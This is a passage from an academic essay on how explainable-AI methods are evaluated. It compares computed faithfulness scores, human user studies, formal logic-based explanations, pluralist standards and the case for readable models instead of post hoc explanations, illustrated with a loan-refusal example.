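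Whether an explanation helps also depends on what its recipient already knows. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, and the explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour but misled strong ones. The strong models could already predict a good deal of it unaided, and the explanations gave them confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Hong and Roth likewise found that explanations helped a weaker model about twice as much as a stronger one. Psychologists have long said that an explanation must suit what its recipient already believes, and this seems to hold when the recipient is a language model too.

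The old split has therefore changed more than it has narrowed. Researchers who use label scores repeat the habits of the computational approach, including relying on a convenient number before anyone has shown what it predicts. But in auditing games and tests of prediction, computer scientists judge an explanation by what its recipient can do with it. They have met the central requirement of the social-science approach without recruiting people.

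Testing explanations on a language model instead of a person is sometimes reasonable. If a company uses a language model to audit its other models, an experiment with that auditor tests the real user on something close to the real task, which is the strongest kind of evidence in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme. The language model is a proxy only when the explanation is meant for a person. But even an automated audit usually ends with a report to somebody who must decide whether to release the model, and a fluent paragraph may persuade that person as easily as it would the shopper reading about fake reviews.

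## Should the two approaches be joined at all?

Auditing games show that the two approaches can be combined, but researchers disagree about whether they should be. Some want evidence about people to shape every method meant for people. Others would first establish that an explanation is true of the model. Still others would accept different standards for different users, or stop explaining opaque models altogether.

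### Explaining something to someone

The case for integration starts from what it means to explain. Miller and colleagues quote Hilton's observation that "someone explains something to someone". On this view, a bank that sends the applicant sixty correct weights she can't follow has described its model without explaining anything to her. Liao and Varshney argue that explainability depends on the person receiving the explanation and isn't built into the model. In *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) similarly call transparency a relationship between an algorithm and its users. If they are right, a researcher who designs a method without evidence about its users has to guess whether it will explain anything to them.

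Recent results support them. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value on tabular risk decisions, keeping the data, model and interface the same. Standard computed scores did not predict how people perceived or used the explanations, and the explanations risked encouraging overreliance without improving people's thinking. The paper recommends using such scores to debug a method, not to replace user studies.

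Miller and colleagues don't ask for a behavioural study in every paper, and they consider purely computational problems worth studying too. LIME's inventors ran a series of studies to learn how people evaluate explanations. Many researchers can't do that, so Miller and colleagues advise them to build on published social science instead.

Published findings may not transfer to new cases. Most of the psychology concerns how people explain accidents and each other's behaviour, and heatmaps that helped people with images of huskies didn't help them with images of foxes. Researchers therefore still have to test the finished method, and if they can always leave that to a later paper, it may never happen.

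### Is it true of the model?

Advocates of a division of labour reply that whether debt led to a refusal depends on the bank's program, and that surveying people can't settle it. Surveys may also favour persuasive explanations over accurate ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation, right or wrong, satisfies users more than none. A researcher who compares a new method only with no explanation can therefore expect a good result whatever the method's quality.

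This objection is strong against satisfaction surveys but weaker against experiments that measure what people can do. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject testing faithfulness by comparing an explanation with the reasons people have marked as correct, because a model that gets a case wrong may have used different reasons.

Researchers in formal XAI go furthest, defining explanations in logic and proving them correct. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, describes two kinds. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output while the other features stay fixed. Neither may include unnecessary features.

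In the small loan example, the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.65, and each of the three features is either bad or typical of an approved applicant.

| Kind | Question | Explanations of her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | Why was she refused? | Missed payments and debt; debt and low income |
| Contrastive | Why wasn't she approved? | Debt; missed payments and low income |

Missed payments and low income don't guarantee a refusal, because her neighbour has both and got a loan. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) identifies this fault in popular methods, citing an explanation that fitted both a refused loan application and an approved one.

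Anchors names the features that supposedly settle a model's output. Marques-Silva reports that the share of its explanations that were incorrect ranged from 3.0% to 99.7% across five datasets, and was 84.4% on the COMPAS re-arrest data. He acknowledges that these checks treat every combination of feature values as possible, including some that may never occur. Later work that accounted for which combinations are realistic found less negative results on average.

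He also constructs a model with four yes-or-no features. In one case, the values of the first three guarantee the output, so the fourth is irrelevant, yet it gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call the use of Shapley values in XAI a provable lack of rigour and survey logic-based replacements. But the fourth feature affects the model's output in other cases, which Shapley values average over. The example shows that SHAP measures something different from relevance in Marques-Silva's sense, and a user could easily confuse the two.

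Miller and colleagues warn XAI researchers against the old theory that explaining something means deducing it, because psychologists no longer accept this as an account of how people explain. An abductive explanation is a deduction of this kind. But Marques-Silva doesn't claim to describe how people explain, and his contrastive explanations address the kind of question that Miller and colleagues consider most important.

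The best reply to formal XAI comes from its own research, which already relies on psychology. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) found that abductive explanations contained 12 features on average for some datasets, more than the "7 ± 2" it treats as the limit for human decision-makers. So it gives up the guarantee and accepts a shorter set that makes the output sufficiently probable. In the loan example, debt alone leads to refusal in three of the four combinations of the other two features, or 75% of the time if all four are equally likely. Whether 75% is good enough depends on what the recipient will do with the explanation. The limit of seven or so is a rule of thumb from research on short-term memory, which didn't test explanations of models.

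Putting correctness first also makes most sense if more correct explanations help people understand the AI better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested this with 200 participants, who saw explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct and predicted the decisions of a simulated AI. The task used artificial data, so prior knowledge couldn't help. Not every difference in correctness affected how well people predicted. Correctness still matters, since an applicant who perfectly understands a wrong explanation may spend a year fixing the wrong thing, but a small gain on a faithfulness score may not help her.

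*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* suggests a way to involve people without rewarding explanations for being persuasive. If a user can follow the steps the model took, she can judge whether they are plausible. An unconvincing explanation would then count against the model, not the explanation method.

### Different standards for different people

Pluralists think the search for one standard is a mistake. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that what makes an explanation good depends on goals, stakeholders and context. Liao and Varshney show how even one person's needs change with the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when she starts using it, but wants its reasoning about a particular patient when she treats him. They add that finding a fault may require a full causal chain, while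 approximate rules may be enough to predict what a system will do.

In *Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI*, Koch and Fortes Rey compare two ways an online shop could explain a recommendation. The shop could list the data behind the recommendation, such as earlier purchases, or describe how the product fits what the shopper is looking for. They believe one system can offer both, but their own example, an app that changes the style of text according to how someone gestures while typing, was still in progress.

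The shop example also shows the problem with unlimited pluralism. "This lens fits your camera" is a good reason to buy a lens, but the system might have recommended it because other people in the same town bought one. A shopper who takes the first statement as the system's reason has been misled, even if she finds it useful. At least one standard should therefore apply to everyone: no one should present an explanation as a description of the model when it isn't one. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) takes a similar position. It treats usefulness as the ultimate goal and accepts that perfect faithfulness may not always be necessary, but still considers a high level of faithfulness important.

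Pluralism can also protect bad methods. If a method's explanations don't help loan officers, its inventor can say they were meant for developers. Naming the user and the task before running the experiment would prevent this. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) claims that existing methods serve none of the main groups well, including end users, developers and auditors. That is too sweeping, since LIME did reveal a flawed classifier to its developers. But pluralists should be able to say whom each method helps.

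### Doing without explanations

Rudin would replace the whole enterprise with models that people can read directly, and complains that the field has strayed from what real problems require. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. He thinks opacity matters when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or to help clinicians and machines decide well together. He compares post hoc explanation, reliance on proven performance and readable models, and judges readable models the most promising.

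Marques-Silva counters that even decision trees, which most researchers consider easy to read, need explaining. In one small tree, a path tests five features although two of them guarantee the output. He accepts that the explanation is still correct with the extra features, and programs can efficiently find the shorter version. This supports adding a tool to the readable model rather than going back to an opaque one. Jacovi and Goldberg also insist that supposedly interpretable models face the same faithfulness tests as post hoc methods. Readable models still need human studies too, since people who saw the workings of a simple price model were worse at correcting its biggest mistake.

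A more radical proposal is to stop treating understanding as a goal. In "Against Interpretability" (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that people want interpretable models to serve other aims, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often pursue those aims by other means. In "The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence" (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam recommend that hospitals rely on rigorous validation rather than require systems to be explainable.

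*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, found 27 publications arguing that AI systems advising clinicians don't have to be explainable, either in general or in certain contexts, and 17 arguing that they do. A major argument against requiring explainability is that doctors can't fully explain their own decisions either, so demanding explanations from AI would be a double standard.

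Validation works best when people can check the outcome and the test data are independent, and less well when the test data contain the same misleading patterns the model relies on. The newsgroup classifier, for example, did well on held-out posts while relying on words like "Posting". Posts from another source might have exposed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to try them. A loan applicant also can't learn from validation whether her own file contains an error.

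Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) reply more broadly in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, arguing that explanations which don't replicate a model's exact reasoning can still improve users' functional understanding, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy needs testing on clinicians, because experiments with laypeople give it little support. Helping clinicians justify their decisions also carries a risk, since a doctor could use a plausible explanation to justify following bad advice.

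### The underlying disagreements

The argument over replacement depends largely on whether understanding is the aim or a means to something else. If it is only a means, explanations have to be compared with other ways of achieving the same end. For example, if the bank's model is right far more often on ordinary applications than on unusual ones, the bank could tell loan officers the two accuracy rates. An officer who knows them may catch as many mistakes as one who reads explanations, without understanding the model. But the applicant can't dispute the refusal without knowing what the bank counted against her, and average accuracy doesn't tell her that.

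The case for a strict division of labour depends on whether correctness can be defined without specifying what an explanation is for. Marques-Silva's definitions seem to do this, but someone still has to decide which inputs are possible, and whether to explain what guaranteed the output or what would have changed it. For models that output a number, Marques-Silva's *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) adds another choice, a threshold for how much the output must change before the change counts. Removing the applicant's missed payments lowers her score from 0.9 to 0.8. That makes no difference if the bank only accepts or refuses, but it matters if the score also sets her interest rate.

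We need to know what an explanation will be used for to choose which claim it should make about the model. Whether that claim is true then depends only on the model, regardless of people's opinions. The computer-science and social-science approaches are both partly right, and they conflict only if one is treated as sufficient on its own.

Cost is harder to settle by argument. A researcher who skips a human study saves money, but loan officers and applicants may be harmed if the explanation fails. The bank may be better placed to pay for a study than the inventor of the method, because it has the users and bears some of the losses. But it has little reason to publish what it learns, so the next bank may have to pay for another study. This matters less if an explanation that helps with one kind of decision usually helps with similar ones, because a few good studies could then serve many users.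 If usefulness varies as much as it did between huskies and foxes, every application will need its own study.

Some of these disagreements would respond to evidence:

| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Integration | Computed scores reliably pick the explanations that help people most, across many tasks |
| Division of labour | People given provably correct explanations do no better than people given ordinary ones |
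| Pluralism | The same explanation works best for developers, auditors and applicants |
| Replacement | People with explanations catch more mistakes than people who know only how often the model errs on each kind of case |

The last comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give one group of loan officers the error rates, another the explanations and a third both. A fourth group should get a readable model, because advocates of replacement could otherwise say that one would have done better. The test of formal explanations is more limited for now, because in 2023 Marques-Silva still described scaling them to neural networks as a problem.

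No result would settle every part of the dispute. If explanations turned out not to improve decisions, people who think a loan applicant has a right to know why the bank refused her would have no reason to change their minds.

### Glossaries, workshops and grants

Researchers who want to join the two approaches also have to work together. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) brought together experts from philosophy, psychology, human-computer interaction and computer science to write *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 27 open problems. They say joint work is difficult partly because so much is published that people have too little time to read outside their own discipline, and partly because disciplines use the same words differently.

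They propose a central platform that sorts research from all the disciplines, shared glossaries, regular joint workshops and conferences, and grants and awards for collaborative projects. They also want standard procedures for user studies, from forming hypotheses to analysing the data. They say that many existing studies have unrepresentative participants, are hard to reproduce and use inappropriate statistics, so funding more studies like these wouldn't help much.

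Longo and colleagues present these measures as untested ideas. A glossary would prevent some misunderstandings, such as the one over "interpretation", which Broniatowski uses in one sense and Erasmus and colleagues use in another, but it wouldn't give computer scientists a reason to recruit participants. Better access to research may not either, since the few papers in Suh and colleagues' sample that cited the 2017 appeal for human testing were about as likely as the rest to run such tests.

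Grants are a more direct way to pay for user studies. Such studies remained uncommon at the main machine-learning conferences years after DARPA's programme began, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it. A funder could test whether the money makes a difference by offering it to a random half of the XAI projects it supports, then counting how many projects in each half tested their methods on people and how many changed a method because of the results.
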